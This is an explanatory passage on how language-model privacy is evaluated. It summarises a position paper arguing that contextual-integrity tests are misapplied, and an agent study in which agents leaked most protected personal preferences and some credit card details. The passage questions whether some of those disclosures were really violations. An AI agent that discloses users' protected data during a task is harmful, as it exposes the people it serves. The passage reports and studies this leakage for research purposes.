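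Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* that many tests misuse contextual integrity. Some treat any disclosure of sensitive information as a violation, and others equate violating privacy with breaking the law. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate her privacy. The full theory also requires judging whether an existing norm is legitimate by considering who gains and who loses from it, which a test cannot do if it only compares a model's behaviour with fixed labels.

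*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) points out that even a norm most people accept may be wrong for a particular person. On average, Guo and colleagues' agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences but only 17.1% of protected credit card details. Yet the study's human annotator thought it appropriate to tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences, since the staff could then provide better service. Some of the "leaked" preferences may therefore be disclosures the guest would have wanted.
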